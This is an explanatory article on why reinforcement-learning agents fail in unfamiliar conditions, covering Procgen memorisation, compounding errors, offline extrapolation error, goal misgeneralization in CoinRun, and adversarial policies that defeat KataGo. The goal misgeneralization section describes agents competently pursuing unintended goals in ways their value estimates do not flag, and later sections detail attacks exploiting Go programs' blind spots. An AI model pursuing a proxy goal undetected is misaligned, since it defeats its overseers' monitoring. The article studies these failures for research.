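# Why AI systems fail in unfamiliar situations, and whether they can detect it themselves

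## How learned agents decide, and what makes a situation unfamiliar

Reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error, has produced game players stronger than any human. Yet these systems can fail badly in conditions their training did not cover, and how far they can detect this themselves is an open question. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the fourth game, it made a mistake at move 79 while estimating its chance of winning at around 70%, and the estimate dropped sharply only at move 87, according to the team's head, Demis Hassabis, quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016).

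### Learning by trial and error

A system of this kind, called an *agent*, repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action that affects what it observes next. A driving program, for example, receives a camera image, turns the wheel, and receives a slightly different image. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number the designers use to measure success. In one version of CoinRun, a simple video game that researchers use for experiments, the agent gets 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In Go, the reward is zero until the game ends, when it depends on whether the agent won or lost.

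The *policy* is the learned rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each available action. The network's weights start out random, so the agent's behaviour does too. The agent acts and receives rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more probable. This repeats many millions of times. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected *return*, the total reward from the starting situation onwards.

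Rewards often arrive long after the action that earned them, so many agents also learn a *value estimate*, a prediction of how well things will turn out from the present situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the usual definition, that the value of a state is the expected return from following a fixed policy from that state. The estimate therefore predicts what will happen if play continues as it did in the training games, and an opponent who plays very differently can make it wrong even if the position on the board is the same. The value estimate is still the natural place to look for a sign of trouble, because it is the only number the system already produces that predicts how well it will do.

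### How an AlphaZero-style program picks a move

Game programs also look ahead. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the classical design, which combines a search function that explores possible continuations with an evaluation function that scores each position. Alan Turing proposed this design in a 1952 paper, and the chess program Deep Blue used it to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's evaluation function came largely from human experts. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, learns its evaluation function from only the rules and games it plays against itself.

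The whole learned part of AlphaZero is one function, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$ (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). A neural network with weights $\theta$ takes the position $s$ and produces two outputs, each from its own "head". The policy head gives $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for every move. The value head gives $v$, the expected result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The earlier AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol had two separate networks for these jobs and learned at first from human expert games (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

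*Tree search* then uses the two heads. The program starts from the current position and follows the tree of continuations it has examined so far, choosing a move at each branching point, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position and runs the network on it once. It then uses the resulting value to update the average score of every move along the path, and adds one *visit* to each move's count. AlphaZero repeated this 800 times per move in training. In match play, it chose the move with the most visits after searching.

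Everything depends on how the walk picks its branches. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, states the rule for KataGo, an open-source Go program of the same family. At each branching point the search takes the move $m$ with the highest score, which in simplified notation is:

$$\text{score}_m = \bar{v}_m + k\,p_m\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + n_m}$$

The term $\bar{v}_m$ is the average evaluation of all the positions examined so far beneath the move, so the search returns to moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploration. Here $p_m$ is the probability that the policy head gave the move before the search began, $n_m$ is the number of visits to the move, and $n$ is the number of visits to all the moves at that point. The fraction therefore grows when the search visits other moves and shrinks when it visits this one. The constant $k$, which Wu set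 to 1.1, controls how much the bonus counts relative to the average. The search mostly follows the policy head early on, but the averages come to matter most as visits accumulate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best move found so far has an average value of 0.5, the search has tried every other plausible move without finding a better one, and one move, to which the policy head assigns a probability of 0.001, has had no visits. KataGo gives an unvisited move a provisional value somewhat below that of the position it is played from, in this case about 0.3. The bonus has to make up the difference of 0.2, which at a probability of 0.001 takes more than 30,000 visits to the other moves. A search of a thousand visits will therefore not examine the move, even if it is the opponent's winning reply.

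So the search checks the network, but not independently, because both terms of the formula come from that same network. Silver and colleagues argue that the averaging in $\bar{v}_m$ protects AlphaZero because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree. This holds when the errors go in both directions, but not when the network overrates a whole class of positions, because then the evaluations beneath a move are all too high, and so is their average.

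### Self-play and its targets

The training games come from *self-play*: the program plays both sides, using the search for every move, and learns from the record. Each position in the record supplies a target for each head. The value head has to predict $z$, the final result of the game (−1, 0 or +1). The policy head has to predict $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the shares of visits that the search gave to the various moves. Training lowers a single measure of error:

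$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, and the middle term penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's choices. The last term keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorising its examples. As the network improves, it makes the search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets to train on. AlphaZero's training for Go took 34 hours and 21 million games.

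The search provides a detailed target for the policy head at every recorded position, but the value head has only what Wu describes as one noisy win-or-loss result for an entire game. If a program lost because it misjudged one corner of the board, the network can't identify that corner from the result alone. Wu therefore also trained KataGo to predict the final owner of every point on the board, and learning became noticeably more efficient.

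Self-play also means that the program's own moves largely determine its training data, because it trains on positions from games between two copies of itself. Developers widen the range of positions. At the start of each search, KataGo, like AlphaZero, mixes random noise into the policy's probabilities (a quarter noise to three quarters policy). KataGo also varies the rules and the board size. But a kind of position that neither copy would play toward can stay rare through millions of games.

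### The training distribution and what lies outside it

The *training distribution* is the range of situations a system met in training and how often each occurred. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the textbook definition, in which test data are *in-distribution* if inputs and correct answers follow the same joint distribution as in training, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if they do not. Under a strict reading, a Go program would be out of distribution whenever an opponent favoured one opening slightly more than self-play did. For studying failures, it is more useful to call an input or condition OOD when the training distribution covers it barely or not at all.

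A new situation is not necessarily an unfamiliar one. Go programs constantly face positions they have never seen, but most of these resemble the training positions in every way that matters. Similarly, in the standard test for Procgen, the set of video games that includes CoinRun, an agent trains on 200 computer-generated levels and then plays new levels drawn from the full range of the same generator.

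Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that an agent's actions help to produce its later inputs, whereas a classifier's inputs come from outside. One poor action can lead an agent into situations that its training barely covered, where its next action is more likely to be poor. They also note that a trained policy is not guaranteed to behave sensibly outside its training distribution. This is because the error measure above corrects the network only on positions that occurred in training. For any other position, the network still returns a full set of move probabilities and a value between −1 and +1, but training has not tested these outputs.

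It matters a great deal what has changed. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) locate changes in five parts of the interaction between an agent and its environment: the starting state, the way a state turns into an observation, the hardware or software that runs the policy, the dynamics of the environment, and the reward. Most of the failures that researchers have studied involve four everyday kinds of change.

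Sometimes only the appearance of a situation is new. *DEEDEE* (2025), a paper on detecting such changes, describes tests in which Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro added noise and motion blur to the screen of the video game Pong, while the ball and paddles moved as before. They also changed the dynamics of Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, by altering gravity. Any single observation can then look ordinary, and the change shows only in how one observation follows from the last.

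A situation can also be unfamiliar because the goal is in a new place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agents got past the obstacles as skilfully as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Finally, familiar parts can appear in a new arrangement. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to stack blocks and must now stack familiar blocks in a configuration it has not built before. Go is close to a pure case, since the stones, the board and the rules stay the same and only the arrangement varies. The opponent's moves are the source of novelty, and for the program, the opponent is part of the environment's dynamics.

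Real deployments combine all of these changes. For a self-driving car, rain and darkness change the appearance of the road, ice changes the dynamics, a new destination changes the goal, and an unknown city has familiar kinds of streets and junctions in a new arrangement. Robustness to one kind of change is a poor guide to robustness to the others. In the benchmarks and experiments that Wibowo and colleagues examined, the ranking of training methods depended on which part had changed, and no method was best in every case.

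They also construct a change that cannot be detected from observations alone. An agent starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored. The image "left" still appears in 70% of starts, so the statistics of what the agent sees are unchanged. The fault can become detectable once the agent moves, because the picture then moves the wrong way.

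### Unusual, wrong, and registered

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the situation is unusual relative to the training distribution, whether the system's output is wrong relative to the true result or the intended goal, and whether anything inside the system registers either fact. An experimenter can answer the first two without consulting the system. Either can be true without the other, as the cases in the table show.

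| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar situation** | A CoinRun agent collects the coin at the far right, where it lay in training | AlphaGo Zero's network, without search, prefers a weaker move in an ordinary self-play position |
| **Unfamiliar situation** | AlphaGo Zero, trained only against itself, beats a different program 100–0 | A CoinRun agent runs past a coin that lies elsewhere |

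AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that directly preceded AlphaZero, learned without human games. Silver and colleagues report that its search usually selected much stronger moves than its network did alone, even on the positions the network was learning from. In a tournament, the network alone reached an Elo rating of 3,055, while the program with search reached 5,185. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four. The network often chose weaker moves mainly because Go is hard and a single pass through a network misses a lot, not because the positions were unfamiliar.

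AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win was against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero had never trained against that version, which had learned from human play, and Silver and colleagues thought AlphaGo Zero might have learned a fundamentally different strategy from the human one. How unfamiliar the positions were is less certain, because AlphaGo Zero had also rediscovered some standard human corner sequences by itself. Still, the match is a reason not to equate novelty with failure, since a detector that predicted failure against every unfamiliar opponent would have been wrong in all 100 games.

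One can test whether a system registers a problem by looking for an internal quantity that changes when the situation becomes unfamiliar or the output is wrong. The absence of such a change proves little, since Rawat notes that reinforcement-learning algorithms can settle on poor policies "without diagnostic indication", and this can happen in familiar situations too. The value estimate is also ambiguous, because a $v$ near zero may mean that the game is evenly balanced or that the network has learned nothing useful about the position. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues compared the agent's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to it at any stage.

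## How reinforcement-learning agents fail in new conditions

Reinforcement-learning agents fail in new conditions in several ways, some much easier to see than others. Some agents have memorised their training levels and play new ones badly. Others make one mistake that takes them into situations where they make more. An agent may also overestimate the value of actions it has rarely tried, or skilfully pursue an unintended goal. Only some of these failures affect the quantities an agent computes as it runs, such as its value estimate.

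### Memorised levels

Researchers long tested game-playing agents on the levels used to train them, so a high score could reflect either skill or memorization of those levels. To separate the two, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, created CoinRun, a game in which a program generates as many levels as needed. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, regardless of the number of levels. The table gives average results over five repetitions for a 15-layer network called IMPALA.

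| Levels in training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |

After training on 100 levels, the agent solved nearly all of them but failed a third of the new ones. The *generalization gap*, the difference between its scores on training levels and new levels, almost disappeared when the agent trained on 16,000 levels.

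An agent trained on a small set of levels can memorise them because it plays each one so many times. An agent that got a new level every time played about two million levels during training, so an agent with only 100 levels would play each one roughly 20,000 times. If it learns to recognise each level and repeat the jumps that worked there, it earns as much reward in training as an agent that has learned to time its jumps. The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent saw only the squares around it, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 mazes.

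*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen. In almost all of them, agents strongly memorised small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to play new levels as well as familiar ones. In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and moved on whenever they finished one, roughly as in the older Atari benchmark. They became competent at the first several levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that carried over to the rest of the game.

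Later work has narrowed the gap for agents with few training levels. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) found one improvement, described in *Impoola*, after a programming mistake removed most of one layer of the IMPALA network and the agent still played well. That layer held 84% of the network's weights, because it received a separate number for every feature at every place in the image. Trumpp and colleagues averaged each feature over the whole image instead, which makes the network less sensitive to where things are. Their largest network scored 17% higher on new Procgen levels than the IMPALA network, with 35% fewer weights. On Procgen's easy setting, the two designs did almost equally well on the training levels, so most of the gain there was in transfer to new ones. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) also reports a significant gain on new Procgen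 levels, from a network that learns to ignore unnecessary relations between the elements of a scene.

A better score on new levels can still be a poor one, however. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared trained agents with a program that pressed buttons at random on the same levels. After 8 million steps, a short training run, agents clearly beat random play on new levels in five of eight games. They did not in Heist, a maze game in which the agent needs keys to reach a gem. Even Heist agents trained for 25 million steps, the amount Procgen's creators recommend for easy levels, averaged only 3.00 on new levels, while random play averaged 3.15. On their 200 training levels they averaged 6.94. A Heist level gives either 10 points or none, so these agents solved about 69% of their training levels and 30% of new ones.

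A small gap between performance on training levels and new ones can also be misleading, because an agent may do poorly on both. Keshari's CoinRun agents solved only about 57% of the levels in each set.

Another way to prevent memorisation is to generate so many levels that the agent rarely sees one twice. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, ran more than a million simulations at once, nearly all with different two-dimensional physics tasks. Their agents kept improving for a trillion steps, whereas agents with the standard settings stopped improving before ten billion. The test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks. So the gap between training and test performance within one generator closes when training covers enough of what it can produce, as happened with CoinRun in 2018,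 but the gap can remain wide for agents limited to a few hundred levels. Neither result covers conditions that the generator never produces.

Keshari found that the *entropy* of an agent's policy is an unreliable guide to failure. Entropy is the usual measure of hesitation, and it is high when the policy spreads its probability evenly over the available actions. A monitor might use it to detect failure if agents that had memorised their levels hesitated on new ones. Entropy was 95% of its maximum in Heist, but it was also 90% in Dodgeball, where the agents beat random play in every run. This is partly because many buttons do the same thing in a given game, and spreading probability over them accounted for a third to two thirds of the entropy. Keshari's figures also average over training levels and new ones, so they don't show whether the agents hesitated more on the new levels.

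### One mistake leads to another

Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 how badly an agent can do when its mistakes affect its later inputs. They studied *imitation learning*, where a program learns from records of an expert's actions instead of from rewards. For example, a program that learns to drive from records of a careful driver gets many examples of driving in the middle of the lane, but hardly any of what to do with two wheels on the verge.

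Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner's action is wrong, measured on situations that the expert meets. The task lasts $T$ steps, and every wrong step costs 1. For simplicity, the expert makes no mistakes and $\varepsilon$ is the same at every step. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in situations that the expert meets. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon$. After that, the learner may be in a situation that the records do not cover, and the low error rate no longer guarantees anything. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which makes $T-t+1$ wrong steps in all. Adding up the possibilities gives

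$$\text{expected cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

Ross and Bagnell's own bound, $\varepsilon T^2$, is looser but allows the error rate to vary from step to step. Under both bounds, the cost can grow with the square of the task's length. A learner that recovered immediately from every mistake would have an expected cost of only $\varepsilon T$.

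With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the learner that always recovers gets one step wrong on average, while the learner that never recovers gets 37 wrong. The second figure comes from adding up the probability of having made a mistake by step $t$, which is $1-0.99^t$, over the 100 steps. It is lower than the formula's upper limit of 50.5 because the formula ignores that a first mistake can happen only once. The growth with the square of the task's length is easiest to see when mistakes are rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, the learner that never recovers gets 4.9 steps wrong in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200, nearly four times as many.

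Most real tasks are more forgiving than this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proposed a remedy in 2011, in which the learner acts and the expert then labels the situations it reached. This brings the growth back to roughly $\varepsilon T$, as long as recovery from those situations is possible. Reinforcement learning gives some of this protection because the agent trains on the consequences of its own actions, including its mistakes. But it practises only the recoveries needed in training conditions. If a driving agent trained on dry roads skids on ice, the car may end up at an angle that never occurred in training and that the agent has not practised correcting.

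Mistakes can also trap an agent in a loop. An agent can draw each action at random according to the probabilities its policy assigns, or it can always take the most probable action. In Miner, a digging game, Keshari's agents averaged 5.93 on new levels when they drew actions from these probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the most probable one. A program pressing random buttons scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that an agent without any randomness can keep repeating a failing path, whereas random play would eventually get out of it. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not isolate it as the cause.

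This makes early detection valuable. If a human takes over ten steps after the first mistake in the 100-step task, the expected number of wrong steps falls from 37 to at most about 6, since the probability of any mistake in 100 steps is 63%. But early detection is difficult because a car that has just begun to drift is still almost in the middle of the lane, and its camera image looks almost normal. The situation becomes easier to recognise as unfamiliar only as the mistakes accumulate.

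### Overrated actions

Many agents learn an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the return from taking each action $a$ in situation $s$, and choose the action with the highest estimate. This favours actions whose return the agent has overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average.

Suppose a familiar action is worth 5 and the agent estimates it correctly. Three untried actions are each worth 4, but the agent's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 2 or 6. The probability that at least one is estimated at 6 is $1-(1/2)^3 = 7/8$. In that case the agent takes an untried action, expecting 6 and getting 4, when it could have had 5. On average, it expects about 5.9 and gets about 4.1. With ten untried actions, it would choose an untried one more than 99.9% of the time. Adding untried actions makes the agent's choices worse because each one is another chance for an overestimate large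 enough to beat the familiar action.

The error also spreads to other situations. After taking action $a$ in situation $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, the agent adjusts $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The target contains a maximum over estimates, so if the agent overrates one action in $s'$, it will come to overrate the actions that lead to $s'$ as well, and then the actions that lead to those.

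An agent that overrates an action can often correct the error by trying the action, getting less than it expected and lowering its estimate. This is impossible in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour because experimenting would be dangerous or expensive, for example in healthcare. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup described the problem in 2019 and called it *extrapolation error*. In one of their experiments, two agents learned from the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other could never try the actions it rated highly, and it did much worse. To address this, they kept the agent close to actions that appear in the record.

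This is safe, but it also rules out untried actions that would have been better. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to separate harmful untried actions from promising ones. Their method, DOSER, uses the recorded actions to train a diffusion model, which is a network that learns to remove noise from examples. To judge a new action, DOSER adds noise to it and has the model restore the original. The model restores familiar actions more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a larger error indicates a less familiar action. If the error exceeds a threshold, a second network predicts the situation the action would lead to. If that situation is unfamiliar, or has a lower estimated value than the one the best familiar action would lead to, DOSER lowers the action's estimated value during training. Otherwise, it gives the action a bonus.

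DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine standard sets of recorded data for simulated walking and running robots, on a scale where 100 is about expert level. The best earlier method in the comparison averaged 93.0, and a widely used method that lowers the value of all untried actions averaged 77.6. Most of DOSER's success seems to come from its unfamiliarity score, since a version that penalised all unfamiliar actions equally still averaged 91.6. Sorting the actions into harmful and promising raised the average by only 1.6 points, and it relies on a learned prediction of what each action leads to, which can be wrong.

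Overestimation makes it especially hard for an agent to detect its own failures. When an agent takes an untried action because it has overestimated the action's value, its value estimate is higher than usual. An alarm triggered by a drop in that estimate would not go off until the bad results began to arrive.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues define *goal misgeneralization* as a case where an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on. They contrast this with a loss of competence, where the agent no longer does anything sensible.

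Their CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin when it was moved from the far right, had trained on 100,000 levels, far more than it takes to close the ordinary generalization gap. But "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so more training on such levels could not have favoured one over the other. The agents picked up the moved coin somewhat more often than they would have run into an invisible one by accident, so the coin had some influence on their behaviour. The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin.

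Agents can also learn to pursue a step towards the intended goal as a goal in itself. In another game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could be used to earn a reward. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which only showed how many keys they had.

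*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that including a few training levels that distinguish the right goal from a wrong one may not be enough to teach an agent the right goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour on a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average score is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. In practice, training stops short of the best possible score by some margin $\varepsilon$, so if $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, an agent with the wrong goal can pass as fully trained. In experiments with simulated mazes, standard training produced agents with the wrong goal until the distinguishing levels made up about 1% of training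 in one game and about 10% in two others.

They also tested a remedy, which chooses training levels by the agent's *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. A simulated mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels come up more often. In that game, the method avoided the wrong goal when such levels made up 1% of the original mix, while standard training needed 10%. The method depends on an accurate measure of the best possible score. When the experimenters supplied the exact figure, the most flexible version avoided the wrong goal even if only one level in 100,000 could reveal it. When that version instead used the agent's best score so far on each level, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. If the agent has never done well on a level, this estimate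 is too low, and the method underestimates the agent's regret.

An agent that has lost its competence gets stuck or dies, so an observer can see that something is wrong without knowing the goal. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gives no such sign. Almost everything on its screen is familiar because only the coin has moved, and it gets past the usual obstacles with the usual actions. Its value estimate does not respond to the coin, so that gives no warning either. Only the reward is missing, and the network does not receive the reward as an input. The reward affects the agent only through the training algorithm, which is no longer running.

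Langosco and colleagues found an inconsistency between the agent's policy and its value estimate. They changed the game so that the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, so a policy that followed it would have stopped there, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases. It had learned a policy of going right and a value estimate that favoured the wall. A monitor that compared the two could have raised an alarm in this test. When the wall is solid, however, both are consistent with running to the end of the level, so the comparison would show nothing unusual as the agent passed the coin.

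Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure could be more dangerous than a loss of competence, because an incompetent agent causes only accidents, while a capable one can use its skills to cause arbitrarily bad results.

### Whether "goal" is the right word

One objection is that the word "goal" attributes too much to the CoinRun agent, a network without memory that turns an image into button presses. It may only have a tendency to press right. The choice of word affects predictions. If a level required a detour to the left, an agent with the goal of reaching the right-hand side would take it, whereas an agent with only a habit of pressing right would get stuck. Langosco and colleagues use the word only for behaviour that looks goal-directed, and they acknowledge that more than one goal may fit what an agent does.

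They also tried to measure goal-directedness, with a method that Orseau and colleagues had proposed in 2018. It takes the path $\tau$ that an agent followed and compares two explanations of it. One assumes that the agent was heading for some goal, and averages the probability of the path over all the goals it might have had. The other assumes that the agent was a "device" following a fixed rule that maps what it observes to an action, and averages over all such rules. Under their formal definition, an agent with low reward shows goal misgeneralization if its paths are on average more probable under the first explanation:

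$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In a small grid world, the method gave the expected answers. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading straight to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07.

This supports the definition more than it supports any claim about CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues constructed the paths to imitate the different kinds of failure, and they did not apply the test to their trained agents. The fixed rules in the comparison could respond only to the type of square directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty space. A rule that could use the agent's position might explain the path to the old location just as well as a goal does. In larger environments, the calculation quickly becomes impractical, and it is hard to decide which possible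 goals to include.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide better evidence from trained agents. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents were then trained again with a different object. After training, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, most of which the agent had never trained on, and ran each of the 276 possible pairs 100 times.

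If the agents had been acting erratically, their choices would have had no consistent order. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, based on the agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs, and used the scores to predict its choices in the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 90% of those remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The training had not required such consistency. This answers part of the objection, because describing these agents as having preferences predicts what they do in new situations. It does not show that the network represents a goal internally.

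The preferences an agent will learn are harder to predict. Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar maze test, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The result may depend on the objects and networks used.

Preferences from the first round of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not share. An agent can therefore appear to have adopted a new goal but still act on an old one when it encounters an object with the old goal's features. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The model was also accurate for types of training sequence that they had not used to fit it.

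## Positions that defeat superhuman Go programs

AlphaGo persistently misjudged some positions, which led it to make mistakes. David Silver, who developed AlphaGo at DeepMind, called these misjudgments "delusions". In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, he says that his team tried many remedies and in the end relied on the program to correct its own errors through trial-and-error learning. They started with a set of 100 misjudged positions, and AlphaZero came to judge all of them correctly without any training aimed at them. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the program overcame the same delusions in roughly the same order.

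Some theory supports this hope. If one of the two copies in self-play happens to exploit a weakness in the program, training makes the exploit more common, and then makes the defence more common too. For games like Go, where one player's win is the other's loss, researchers have proved that idealised versions of self-play converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The proofs do not cover real programs, which learn with a neural network from a limited number of games. A set of 100 known errors also gives no information about errors that nobody has noticed yet.

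### An opponent trained against one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for unnoticed errors in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They froze a KataGo network so that it no longer learned, and trained a second program, the *adversary*, in games against it.

The adversary was trained much as AlphaZero is, with two changes. It learned only from its own moves, since its task was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. And whenever its tree search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it ran KataGo's network and sampled a move from the network's output probabilities, instead of treating KataGo as a copy of the adversary. This method required being able to run KataGo's network on any position, but not having access to its weights.

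An adversary with random weights loses almost every game against a strong opponent, which gives it little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started by training theirs against early versions of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, they strengthened the opponent, first by switching to later versions and then by giving the latest version more search.

The two adversaries that came out of this training were very weak players, so their wins against KataGo point to a blind spot rather than greater skill at Go. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both. The stronger adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

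### The passing trick

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

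At the end of a game, human players agree which stones are "dead", or unable to escape capture, and remove them before counting. KataGo was playing under computer rules that count the board as it stands, so an empty area bordered by both colours belongs to nobody. The first adversary took one corner for itself and left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo should have captured those stones but passed instead, and the adversary then passed too and won the count.

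A program trained to beat KataGo won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's own. An earlier KataGo network, also playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed its stones at random.

Some observers thought that KataGo passed as a human would, because it had already won by human standards. Wang and colleagues reject this explanation because they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play and it had trained on the rules they used. The weakness is still limited. The trick worked against KataGo without search, which plays only at about the level of a weak professional, but failed when KataGo used 32 visits per move. With a simple fix that prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost every game.

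### Capturing a ring

They then trained a new adversary against KataGo with this fix in place, and it found a different strategy, the *cyclic attack*. In a typical game, the adversary played poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board that a good player would consider dead. KataGo surrounded the group with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74 onwards, the adversary slowly enclosed the ring.

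The ring was now between two sets of enemy stones and was running out of liberties. KataGo could still have saved it with simple moves that, according to the team's Go expert, even someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring could no longer escape. KataGo had been far ahead, but it lost the game because it lost the ring. In such games, its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture.

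The table shows how often the adversary beat KataGo without the passing fix. The adversary itself used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any human at 128 visits, and that ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. More search helps, but not enough to make KataGo safe. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since each covers only 50 games.

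They estimated that training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, put the figure at 10%. That is arguably a lot of computation for finding a single weakness. No program plays Go perfectly, so any program that has stopped learning must lose to some sequence of moves, and an opponent that can practise against it a million times might be expected to find one. If the adversary had done only that, its success would depend on details of one network, and the attack would not work against other programs or when a human tried it.

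### The same flaw in other programs

The attack sometimes works against other superhuman programs too. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a novice would normally win no games, and the adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies.

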